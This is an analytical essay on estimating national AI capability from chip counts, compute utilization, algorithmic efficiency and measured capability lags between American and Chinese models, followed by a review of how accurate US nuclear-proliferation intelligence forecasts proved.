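Meituan did not name the chip, but its description fits Huawei's Ascend 910B, which is rated at 376 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 50,000 of them would finish the run in six days. Huawei has reported that about 30% of rated speed went into useful calculation in one of its own large runs, which would lengthen the six days to about 20. Chips also fail, and the cluster must then restart from its last saved copy. If the run makes progress 60% of the time, near the middle of the range Cunningham considers, it takes about 34 days. On these assumptions, the cluster would have delivered 18% of its rated compute. Meituan has not published the actual duration.

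Much of the loss comes from chips waiting for one another. They constantly exchange results during training, so one slow machine can hold up thousands. Nvidia's links between chips are more than twice as fast as the ones Huawei built for its CloudMatrix system, which joins 384 chips to work as one large machine. Meituan says the way it grouped its chips raised training speed by about 30% with the same number of chips.

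Software accounts for some of the rest. Nvidia's programming tools, CUDA, are twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which developers describe as unstable and badly documented. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei has sent teams of engineers to large customers to get their training code running. Chips from different makers also use different software and links, so a laboratory can't easily combine them in one training run, even though a national total counts Huawei's chips, Cambricon's and smuggled Nvidia chips together. The smaller makers' chips are still useful for experiments and for serving users, which frees the large uniform clusters for training.

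Electricity also limits how many chips a country can run. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Huawei chips draw about 23 megawatts, and by Liang's ratio they do the work of roughly 10,000 H100s. That is 2.3 kilowatts for each H100 replaced, about double what an H100 installation needs. China has enough electricity for this. McGuire (2025) argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the country is badly short of chips, but judges that it equals or surpasses the United States in generating electricity. A country with a weak grid may run out of power before it runs out of chips, so an estimate of its computing capacity should use whichever limit is lower.

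### Who uses the chips

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five American developers use, whoever owns it:

| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
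| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so counting chips by owner would put two of the three largest users near zero. OpenAI was using about as much compute as all the chips inside China could supply. The five together had about 6.1 million H100e, or 30% of the world total. The other 70% was used for everything else, including recommendation feeds, cloud customers' workloads and the Chinese industry.

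The figures also change quickly. OpenAI has disclosed that its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew even faster, seventeenfold over the two years, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Nothing comparable exists for Chinese developers, whose chips are spread over dozens of companies. That matters because a training program needs far more compute than its final run uses. A laboratory first tests designs and data on smaller models, and after the final run it refines the finished model. Cunningham puts the final run at a fifth or less of a program's compute. On that basis, the 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 imply a program of at least about 14 million chip-hours.

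Cunningham applies this to Kimi K3, a model the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026. A cluster of 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips could finish the main training run in about 49 days, or 33 to 146 days depending on utilization and failures. The whole program would need 50,000 to 100,000 of these chips for much of a year. China can make that many, but a ministry or company would have to divert them from paying customers.

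### Effective compute

Methods improve over time, as chips do. Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much less computing a given result takes than in a base year. If new methods have halved the computing a result requires since the base year, a cluster of 100,000 H100e has an effective compute of 200,000 H100e.

Suppose a country has a tenth of the leader's chips and its efficiency triples every year. It makes up the shortage after t years, where 3ᵗ = 10:

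t = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

This holds only if the leader buys no chips and learns no new methods. If the leader's efficiency doubles each year while the follower's triples, the follower needs 5.7 years to close the tenfold gap. If both triple, the gap never closes. Since researchers read each other's papers and download each other's models, similar rates of improvement are a reasonable starting assumption.

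Tripling is close to the most widely cited estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. At that rate, the answer in the example becomes 2.2 years. The paper's 95% range, from five to 14 months, gives 1.4 to 3.9 years.

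Epoch AI's model data allow a rough check on how fast training efficiency improves. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The version of DeepSeek V3 released two years later took 3.4 × 10²⁴, about a sixth as many, and scored higher. Efficiency therefore rose at least 2.5-fold a year between these two models, though one pair could easily be unrepresentative.

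There may also be no single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the historical gain came from methods whose advantage grows with compute, and that progress for small models has been far slower than people assumed. If that pattern continues, a country with small clusters gains less from each new idea than the leader does, and the 2.1-year figure is optimistic even if the leader stands still.

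### The compute gap and the capability lag

If compute predicts capability, a country with far fewer chips should have worse models. Evaluators usually express the difference as a lag, the time since the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one today. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, measures it by treating models as students and test questions as exam items. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, choosing the values so that this formula fits the results:

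P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

The formula puts models that took somewhat different tests on a single scale. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a similar method.

CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, matched one OpenAI had released the previous December. The analyst who writes as scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's lag on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

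| Chinese model | Measured by | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models since 2023 | Epoch AI, Capabilities Index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen tests | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The two results for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ because they come from different tests. It scored 96% on problems from a high school mathematics competition, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI has never published, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can prepare for public tests, and many models now score near the maximum on the easier ones. CAISI also committed to its list of tests before seeing the results. CAISI is an American agency judging a rival's product, but the British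 AI Security Institute has reached similar figures. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute found the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A lag of four to eight months is a fair summary for the middle of 2026.

Gaps in percentage points are less useful. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%. At the end of October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced its index with a harder one. By early December, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the new index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to a column by Qi Ruifeng on the Chinese site iFeng, which adds that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth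 in the world on the old version. Nobody can tell from these scores how much the gap widened and how much of it the old test had failed to measure.

The compute gap gives a prediction to compare with the measured lag. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven. According to McGuire, the compute in a frontier training run has grown 4.2 times a year. Multiplying by 2.8 for better methods, the effective compute of the frontier grows about twelvefold a year. A follower with the same methods and a seventh of the chips should then be behind by:

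log 7 / log 12 ≈ 0.8 years, or a little over nine months

Using the two ends of Ho and colleagues' range instead gives lags of about seven and a half and eleven and a half months. So a very simple model built on chip counts predicts a lag only somewhat longer than the one evaluators measured. In the model, a sevenfold shortage of chips causes a lag of months rather than years because the frontier advances so fast that a seventh of today's chips is enough to match where it was less than a year ago.

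The model does worse when applied to anything smaller than the two national totals. Chinese compute is split among many developers, so the compute gap between individual laboratories is wider. If that gap were 25-fold, the formula would predict a 16-month lag. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 145 after an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ training operations. xAI's Grok 4, released four months earlier, scored 147 after perhaps 5 × 10²⁶, or 120 times as many. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Grok 4 used about 12 times as much compute for nearly the same score.

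Compute also doesn't predict which countries will compete at all. If 82% of the compute is in the United States and China, other countries have 18%, almost twice China's share. Yet none of their laboratories is close to the leading Chinese ones. Their chips are scattered, and foreign firms rent many of them. In scaling01's judgment, Europe has the money and the people but has shown no serious interest. Even in the leading country, turning compute into competitive models can take a while. In July 2026, scaling01 found Google's models behind Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index, although Google DeepMind had been using 1.6 million H100e. By December, Google's Gemini 4 Neon was level with OpenAI's best model on the index's new version.

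### DeepSeek, Huawei chips and learning from other models

DeepSeek is the usual example of a laboratory that achieved more than its chips seemed to allow, and its models do run efficiently. CAISI compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper to run on five of seven tests. Part of the saving comes from designs that activate only a small part of the model at a time.

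A claim that DeepSeek no longer needs Nvidia would be harder to support. The company said it had optimized V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that Ascend chips did some of the training. But pre-training, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens, takes large clusters of chips working in sync. Much of the later refinement consists of having the model produce answers and scoring them, which separate groups of chips can do on their own. Cunningham concludes that 16,000 Ascend chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's user traffic and much of its refinement work, but that no public evidence shows they did the pre-training.

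LongCat is better evidence that Chinese chips can be used for pre-training, but it is a weaker model, roughly level with Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

Another way to save compute is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has said several times that it traced such attempts to Chinese laboratories. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and it suggests that distillation may explain K3's uneven results. K3 beat the leading American models at designing web pages. But in the test described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 failed on all 41 software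 flaws to produce an exploit that takes full control of the target, while the best American models succeeded on about 20. A distilled model would tend to do well at tasks the stronger model is often given and poorly at tasks it refuses. But a company that concentrated on what customers pay for would get similar results, so the pattern is weak evidence of distillation.

If a follower depends heavily on distilling the leader's models, its public models overstate what it could build after losing access to the leader's outputs. It would also find it difficult to overtake the leader through distillation. An estimate of what a country could do alone, such as in a war, should assume a longer lag than evaluators measure in peacetime.

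### The case that shortages bind

McGuire counters that efficiency has hidden a worsening shortage of compute. Huawei's output is small and Nvidia's is growing faster. In December 2025 McGuire predicted that, even with very generous assumptions, Huawei would make about 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, made with much more information, is just under 4%. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its main constraint, most recently, according to McGuire, in its V3.2 technical paper.

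Events in November 2026 support this view. The United States restricted the overseas data centers where Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips, while American developers made distillation harder. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes an industry losing access to chips and distillation at the same time. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to go from six months to twelve or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases every six months, and six months old if it releases every twelve. Moving to a twelve-month interval would therefore add three months to the typical measured lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier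 on its release day as the last one.

The record up to July 2026 is less favorable to McGuire. The lag on cyber tasks shrank while the American fleet was growing much faster than the Chinese one. After K3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert lowered an estimate of six to nine months to three to five months in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. The December index is more favorable to McGuire, but the test changed, and a few months of data after a new rule can't settle the matter.

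Both sides may be right. A shortage first reduces how many users a laboratory can serve and how many experiments it can run at once. Only a much more severe shortage stops it from training a good model. McGuire's argument is therefore strongest for commercial competition and for other uses that require huge numbers of copies of a model. scaling01 makes the same point about war, arguing that a million of the latest chips would matter more than a few months' lead on a test. McGuire's argument is weakest for a state that wants one capable model for a limited staff.

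### Unreleased models

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and laboratories have better ones. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced it on April 7 and released Fable 5, a public model of similar ability, in June. For about three and a half months, then, comparisons of public models understated what Anthropic had built. On a test of building software exploits, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57% and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's public flagship until Fable 5, at 38%.

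The measured lag between two countries is therefore the lag between their releases. If American laboratories hold models back for longer, because of safety testing or legal uncertainty, the true gap is wider than the measured one. scaling01 thinks they do, and would add about a month for testing alone. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model, which doesn't suggest it was holding back finished work, though it may have had a stronger model in training.

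The estimated lag also depends on whether an analyst measures back from the follower's newest model or forward from the leader's. Kimi K3 matched a model about five months old, but on scaling01's trend line, Chinese models reach the level of Mythos Preview only in March 2027, eleven months after its announcement. The longer figure is more useful for estimating when a rival will have a capability that the leader has just demonstrated.

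The public record is an even weaker guide to a government program, because a ministry has no customers and no reason to release anything. A published model shows that a country has reached at least that level, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it hasn't.

### Counting researchers

Analysts count AI researchers by where they come from, where they work or what they publish, and the leading country depends on the method. MacroPolo, a research group that focused on China, studied researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the strongest group, about 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Measuring China's capacity by origin would therefore have included many researchers who worked in the United States.

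According to Caixin Global's summary of the 2026 AI Index, China produced 41% of top papers, but the United States produced 50 leading models to China's 30. The papers cover the whole field, including vision, robotics and theory, and only a small part of that work helps train frontier language models.

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about two hundred researchers who wrote DeepSeek's five main papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train the people it needs without help from foreign universities.

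A later Carnegie Endowment study found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still in the United States in 2025. This is compatible with the DeepSeek result, though the two seem to conflict on retention, because the studies sampled different groups. Almost by definition, researchers on DeepSeek papers had stayed in China or returned, while those in Carnegie's sample had already chosen to leave. Neither study shows what share of all Chinese researchers go abroad and come back, which a forecast of the national supply would need.

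The Hoover study is more informative about scale. About two hundred people produced models that alarmed a much larger American industry, so the national headcount, which runs to many thousands, can't have been the limit. The team succeeded because one company hired capable people, gave them chips and let them work on a single goal. Headcounts don't measure management, though poor management has ruined weapons programs that had enough staff. They also don't account for secrecy. Companies publish less as their methods become valuable, and researchers who join a classified project may stop publishing altogether, so a country's paper count could fall just as its program expanded.

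A talent count, like a chip count, is most useful near the minimum needed for a frontier model. For talent, that minimum is probably a few hundred people, including some who have already kept thousands of chips working together for weeks. Meituan reports that its engineers working on LongCat divided the work among the chips in six ways and built systems to catch random memory errors. An analyst can look for this kind of experience in the technical reports that companies publish with their models. In a country where nobody has published such a report, a large number of AI graduates is weak evidence that anyone there could run a cluster of thousands of chips.

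## Checking the method against nuclear forecasts

Too few forecasts based on chip counts have come due to show how often they are right, but forecasts of nuclear programs are old enough to check. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum from the agency's director to President Truman, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949.

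### The Soviet bomb

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) shows that American analysts' forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb got worse as they revised it. In October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By 1948 they had settled on the late end of that range, although they had learned little about the program. They repeated that date five days before the Soviet test of August 29, 1949, and again on September 20, when American scientists had already found radioactive debris from the test in the air (Burr 2009).

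Soviet secrecy hid the laboratories and reactors, so the analysts relied on what they could measure: uranium, industrial capacity and the time the American project had taken. Their figure for Soviet uranium reserves came from prewar geological surveys, and by 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts didn't know about. Uranium had seemed the most reliable of the three measures because the United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. The United States and Britain had also taken control of foreign sources and restricted exports of processing equipment.

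Better evidence arrived that winter from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. An engineer there reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, and by January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much was to extract uranium metal from ore, and shipping papers showed rail cars of it leaving for a uranium works near Moscow. The quantity implied that the Soviets could be producing as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts credited them with only about 2,700 tons of uranium, including reserves, which would have lasted less than four years at that rate. In June 1947 the analysts trusted their estimate of the Soviet uranium supply over the evidence of what the Soviets were actually doing, and concluded that the Soviets couldn't support a project of that size and that the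 program was going badly.

Their June 1947 report also relied on the American timeline. It assumed that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor like the one the United States first ran in December 1942. The first American bomb test came 31 months later, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the date the report called the "absolute lower limit". The Soviets tested a bomb four months before that date, so they were either further along in 1947 than the analysts believed or faster than the Americans had been. Steury lists advantages the American project lacked: published information, stolen secrets, German scientists and the certainty that a bomb would work. According to Burr, the spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

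By the summer of 1948, the CIA had decided that its estimate of Soviet uranium was too low. It raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviets would have by 1955 but did not change its predicted date for the first one. If the CIA expected a late bomb because the Soviets lacked uranium, the higher uranium estimate should have led it to predict an earlier date.

The agency was also watching an input the Soviets didn't need. A plutonium reactor then required either heavy water or very pure graphite. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts that the CIA knew the Soviets were producing heavy water on a large scale but not that they had chosen graphite for their plutonium reactor, so even a perfect count of heavy water would not have given the date of the bomb.

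The judgments about Soviet industry were cruder. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes how General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, asked the executives who had built its plants how long the Soviets would need. They doubted that the Soviet Union had enough skilled workers or precise enough tools, and Groves predicted that a bomb would take 20 years. But the president of DuPont, which had built the American plutonium plant, thought the Soviets could build one in "at least four or five years" if they already had the basic plans. Counted from June 1945, that meant 1949 or 1950, which was close to the actual date. A Union Carbide executive, discussing a different process, said ten years without American knowledge. Soviet knowledge therefore mattered as much as industrial capacity, and Groves didn't know how much Soviet spies had obtained.

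Houghton blames mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do things the way one's own side did. In a later book he put more weight on the breakup of the centralized wartime system for atomic intelligence. In Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable*, the reviewers were not persuaded. McDonnell thinks the main difficulty was getting any information out of Stalin's Soviet Union, and Gallagher and Rovner blame the exclusion of outside scientists, who might have challenged the official view. Lack of access explains why the evidence was thin, but not the treatment of the Bitterfeld reports, which were timely, detailed and from a well-placed source.

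The size of the CIA's error depends on which of its dates is used. Its director told Congress that the agency had been off by only "a few months", which is roughly right for the mid-1950 date. The date it considered most probable was off by almost four years. British intelligence, which also reasoned mainly from uranium, forecast a bomb by January 1951 and was off by less than a year and a half. So a forecast based on uranium did not have to be as far off as the American one.

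### Twelve estimates of who would be next

One bad forecast is weak evidence against a method. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) notes that the standard solution is to evaluate many judgments at once.

In a chapter of Wenger, Jasper and Dunn Cavelty's *The Politics and Science of Prevision* (2020), Jonas Schneider checked the accuracy of the 12 declassified US assessments, dated 1957 to 1991, of how far nuclear weapons would spread worldwide. He counted only statements that events could prove wrong, such as that a country "will" or "is likely to" build a bomb, and ignored statements that it "might" or "could". None of the 12 assessments was right about every country. Eight strongly overestimated how many states would pursue or acquire nuclear weapons in the period they covered, usually ten years. Three slightly underestimated the number, and in one the errors canceled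 out.

Schneider proposes that the analysts relied too heavily on technical capability, and suggests two ways this inflated their forecasts. One is that analysts who didn't know whether a government wanted a bomb inferred from its reactors and laboratories that it did. The other, for which Schneider draws on the political scientist Jacques Hymans, is that many governments run weapons programs badly, so a count of buildings and equipment makes a bomb look closer than it is.

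Schneider counts between 40 and 50 countries with the industry and expertise to develop nuclear weapons. About 35 have at some point started a weapons program, and ten have acquired an arsenal. A forecaster who expected every capable country to build one would have been wrong at least three times out of four. A forecaster who knew which countries had started, and expected them all to finish, would still have been wrong about roughly 25 of the 35. Some of those 25 changed their minds and others failed, so these figures don't show how much of the error came from each.

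India illustrates the first mechanism. By the 1960s it had advanced nuclear facilities. US intelligence knew a lot about them but almost nothing about what Indian leaders wanted. The estimates of 1964 and 1966 both predicted that India would soon build nuclear weapons, and the only reason they gave for a change in its policy was that "internal pressures" would probably rise. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, called the explosion peaceful, and did not build an arsenal for many years.

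In 1974, US intelligence had "no reliable information" about Taiwan's plans but still judged that Taiwan would probably have a bomb by the mid-1980s. The estimate suggested that the program had grown partly because its staff had grown, until "feasibility became an independent justification of sorts". Taiwan later gave up the option of building a bomb.

The error about Argentina came from a facility. An estimate from 1982 described one then under construction as useful, in practice, only for making nuclear explosives. Argentina never sought such explosives, according to Schneider. The same document, the CIA's *Nuclear Proliferation Trends Through 1987* (1982), contains a table of countries with the earliest date at which each could test a bomb:

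| Country | Earliest possible test |
|---|---|
| South Africa | Any time |
| Pakistan | 1983 |
| Argentina | 1984 |
| Taiwan | 1985 |
| Brazil, South Korea | Late 1980s |
| Iraq, Libya | 1990s |

Of these eight countries, only Pakistan has openly tested a nuclear weapon, and it did so in 1998, fifteen years after the date in the table. South Africa built bombs in secret and later dismantled them. North Korea, which tested one in 2006, isn't in the declassified table. The table gives only the earliest dates at which tests were possible, so these outcomes don't make it wrong, but it would have been a poor guide to which countries were most likely to test next.

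### The 1985 review

In *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1985), the National Intelligence Council, the senior panel that approves National Intelligence Estimates, looked back over the estimates of 1966, 1974 and 1982 to find out why there had been so little proliferation. The council noted that no additional country had openly acquired nuclear weapons since China's first test in 1964, despite decades of warnings.

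The review's main criticism was of "straight-line projections". Analysts took a country's recent pace in acquiring nuclear technology and projected when it would have enough plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb, which gave a date by which it could test. They acknowledged that politics, security and money would also affect the country's decision, but found these hard to specify, so the technical date dominated the forecast. The National Intelligence Council thought this made proliferation look inevitable, as if each new piece of equipment brought the decision closer.

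Events often held nuclear programs back. Falling demand for energy weakened the case for nuclear power, and foreign debt left countries such as Brazil short of money for imported equipment. The exporting countries stopped selling the most sensitive plants, so Argentina and Pakistan had to build their own from small components. The United States put pressure on countries that depended on it for protection. The council believed that the most important effect of these obstacles was delay, because it gave domestic opponents time to make their case, and a government that couldn't build a bomb for ten years might no longer want one by then. A straight-line projection doesn't account for governments changing their minds.

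The council also found that the meaning of "proliferation" had changed from one estimate to the next without explanation. In 1966 and 1974 it meant weapons. In 1975 it meant the ability to set off a crude explosion, and by 1982 analysts were counting facilities that might contribute to that ability. Each change made the question easier to answer from technical data alone, since an analyst can forecast that a country will finish a plant without knowing what the country wants it for. AI forecasts can easily make a similar gradual shift, from military systems to data centers.

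### Two hundred judgments, scored one at a time

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, reached a more favorable result, scoring each judgment separately instead of each document as a whole. He collected statements from seven National Intelligence Estimates, dated 1957 to 1966, about whether a particular country intended, or would come to intend, to get nuclear weapons. He set aside 54 that were too vague to test, such as that a country "might" build a bomb, and expressed each of the remaining 199 as a probability (Miller, *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*). A judgment counted as correct if it gave the event more than a 50% chance and the event happened in the stated period, or less than a 50% chance and it didn't.

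Close to 80% were correct, but the average hides a sudden improvement. The share was 38.9% in 1957, 56% in 1958 and 91.7% in 1960, and it stayed above 80% in the estimates of 1961 and 1963. The analysts also became much better at knowing how sure to be:

| Stated chance | Came true, 1957–58 | Came true, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 43% of 14 | 94% of 31 |
| 95% | 80% of 5 | 82% of 11 |
| 75% | 35% of 17 | 76% of 33 |
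| 20% | None of 3 | 16% of 25 |
| No chance | None of 1 | 9% of 35 |

In the 1950s, when US intelligence stated a forecast as certain, a policymaker would have done better to bet against it. When Miller repeated the analysis with another scholar's list of which countries had sought weapons, the early forecasts had a Brier score (the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes) of 0.381. Lower scores are better, and giving every event a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. The score for 1960 to 1966 was 0.147.

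Analysts' accuracy may have improved partly because they said "no" more often, which is usually the right answer. About three quarters of the early judgments predicted proliferation, compared with a third of the later ones. But the predictions of proliferation also improved, from 44% correct to 84%, so the analysts had become better at picking out the countries that were interested in nuclear weapons.

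### Why Miller credits learning

The 1958 estimate was a clear failure, and an internal review that year found too little reporting on the politics behind other countries' nuclear decisions. The State Department then asked its embassies to find out more. Miller finds that accuracy improved most for the countries the agencies had made intelligence targets in 1958. After adjusting for other differences, he finds that the share of correct judgments rose by about 70 percentage points for those countries and by 14 for the rest, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. Much of the improvement came from Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. The estimates had wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions to each of them at least twice in the 1950s.

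Satellites probably don't explain the improvement, even though it came just after the United States introduced its first photographic satellites, called Corona, in mid-1959. They photographed nuclear sites in China, India, Israel, Taiwan and North Korea, whereas the estimates had improved for Japan and allies in Europe. Of the countries photographed, the estimates covered only China and Israel both before and after 1958, and they became more accurate for China but less accurate for Israel. Photographs also don't show what a government intends to do with a reactor, and analysts found the pictures of India's sites of little use for judging its intentions.

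Other explanations don't fit the timing well. President Kennedy made proliferation a higher priority, but he did not take office until 1961. The membership of the board that supervised the estimates hardly changed between 1958 and 1960. Analysts also did not protect their record by hedging more, since the share of vague statements fell slightly, from about 25% to 21%.

Schneider's related explanation is that many of the countries of concern in the 1960s were American allies, where many American officials knew people in government. From the 1970s the countries of concern were mostly developing ones where the United States had few such contacts, and overestimates returned. But access alone can't explain the improvement, because Sweden and West Germany were just as open in 1957. The likeliest explanation is that American officials could find out what these governments wanted and, after 1958,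 made more effort to do so. In a closed country the same effort might have achieved much less.

Miller's 199 judgments are also not all independent. West Germany, Japan, India, China and Sweden account for 86 of them, and an analyst who had once worked out that Sweden would not build a bomb could be right in every later estimate by repeating that judgment. The evidence for a real improvement is still good, but it comes from perhaps a few dozen countries and one decade.

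### Why other studies reach different verdicts

Alex Bollfrass rates US intelligence even more highly. He compared American, British and German records of how well the agencies had tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War, and summarized the results for the political science site Good Authority. British and American estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. Among errors after 1960, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates, the reverse of Schneider's finding.

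Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount agree with Schneider. Their conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), examined 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons and found far more overestimates than underestimates or correct estimates. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, reports that Montgomery counted nine overestimates in 16 cases, including the overestimates of Libya, Iran and North Korea. Montgomery blames the errors mainly on existing policy. In his view, American assessments of North Korea followed relations between the two countries, becoming more ominous when relations worsened. He also found that foreign help did less for these programs than Washington feared. Libya and Iraq received a lot of help and still failed, which fits Hymans's point about how hard it is to run a program.

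The four studies ask different questions:

| Study | Question | What counts as one case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider | How many states will seek or get weapons? | A whole estimate | 8 of 12 much too high |
| Miller | Does this country want weapons, or will it? | One statement | Close to 80% correct |
| Bollfrass | What is this country's nuclear status and progress? | One assessment | Over 90% correct |
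| Montgomery | How well did the US judge this program? | A country that sought weapons | 9 of 16 too high |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the forecasts are scored. Suppose an estimate covers 20 countries and predicts that five will build a bomb, but only two of those five do, and none of the other 15 does. The estimate is correct for 17 of the 20 countries, or 85%, but it predicted more than twice as many new nuclear states as appeared. Something similar happened with the real estimate of 1974. Miller found 89% of its judgments correct, while Schneider treats it as one of the alarmist ones, partly because of Taiwan.

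The choice of countries also affects how accurate forecasts appear. Most countries in most years have no weapons program, so a study that includes them will contain many easy correct answers. Montgomery and Mount studied only countries that had tried to get nuclear weapons. Their result is therefore a better guide to how analysts perform on difficult cases, but not to how often they raise false alarms about countries with no program.

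The definition of success also matters. India is one of Schneider's main examples of failed forecasts because it didn't build an arsenal when forecast to do so. In Miller's data, 83% of the judgments about India are correct because they are scored on whether a country pursued weapons. A 1964 forecast that India would have the bomb within ten years could be scored as correct because India set off a nuclear explosion in May 1974, or as wrong because it had no bombs to put on its aircraft.

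Later evidence has also changed some of the scholars' verdicts. In 2010 Montgomery doubted American claims that North Korea had a uranium enrichment program. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working centrifuge plant. The earlier claims may still have exaggerated how advanced the program was, but they are no longer a clear overestimate.

Schneider and Bollfrass report opposite errors, and both can be real. When analysts don't know whether a government wants a bomb, they tend to assume it will build one if it can, so they predict too many nuclear states. When a government is already working on a bomb in secret, analysts see only part of the work and underestimate its progress. The Soviet forecast was an example of the second error. Nobody in Washington doubted that Stalin wanted a bomb, but analysts still expected it later than it came.

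### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can look alarmist in hindsight because someone acted on it and prevented what it predicted. In 1965 a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, warned President Johnson that if India and Japan followed China in building the bomb, nobody would be able to stop it from spreading further. Johnson made a treaty with the Soviet Union a priority, which led to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968. After India's test in 1974, another government study raised the possibility that ten more states would follow, and the United States organized the main exporting countries to restrict nuclear sales. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, Miller's earlier research found that a US policy of making aid conditional on nuclear restraint, which began in 1976, persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to hold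 off on building weapons.

Schneider replies that his results stay the same after he controls for this effect, although the chapter doesn't show how he did so. His history offers a second answer, because the warning that moved Johnson didn't come from the intelligence agencies. Their 1964 estimate firmly predicted only one new nuclear state, India, and the White House ignored it in favor of the committee's. The timing also fits the objection poorly, since the agencies had dropped most of their mistaken forecasts about European countries by 1960, several years before Washington began to treat proliferation by its friends as a serious problem.

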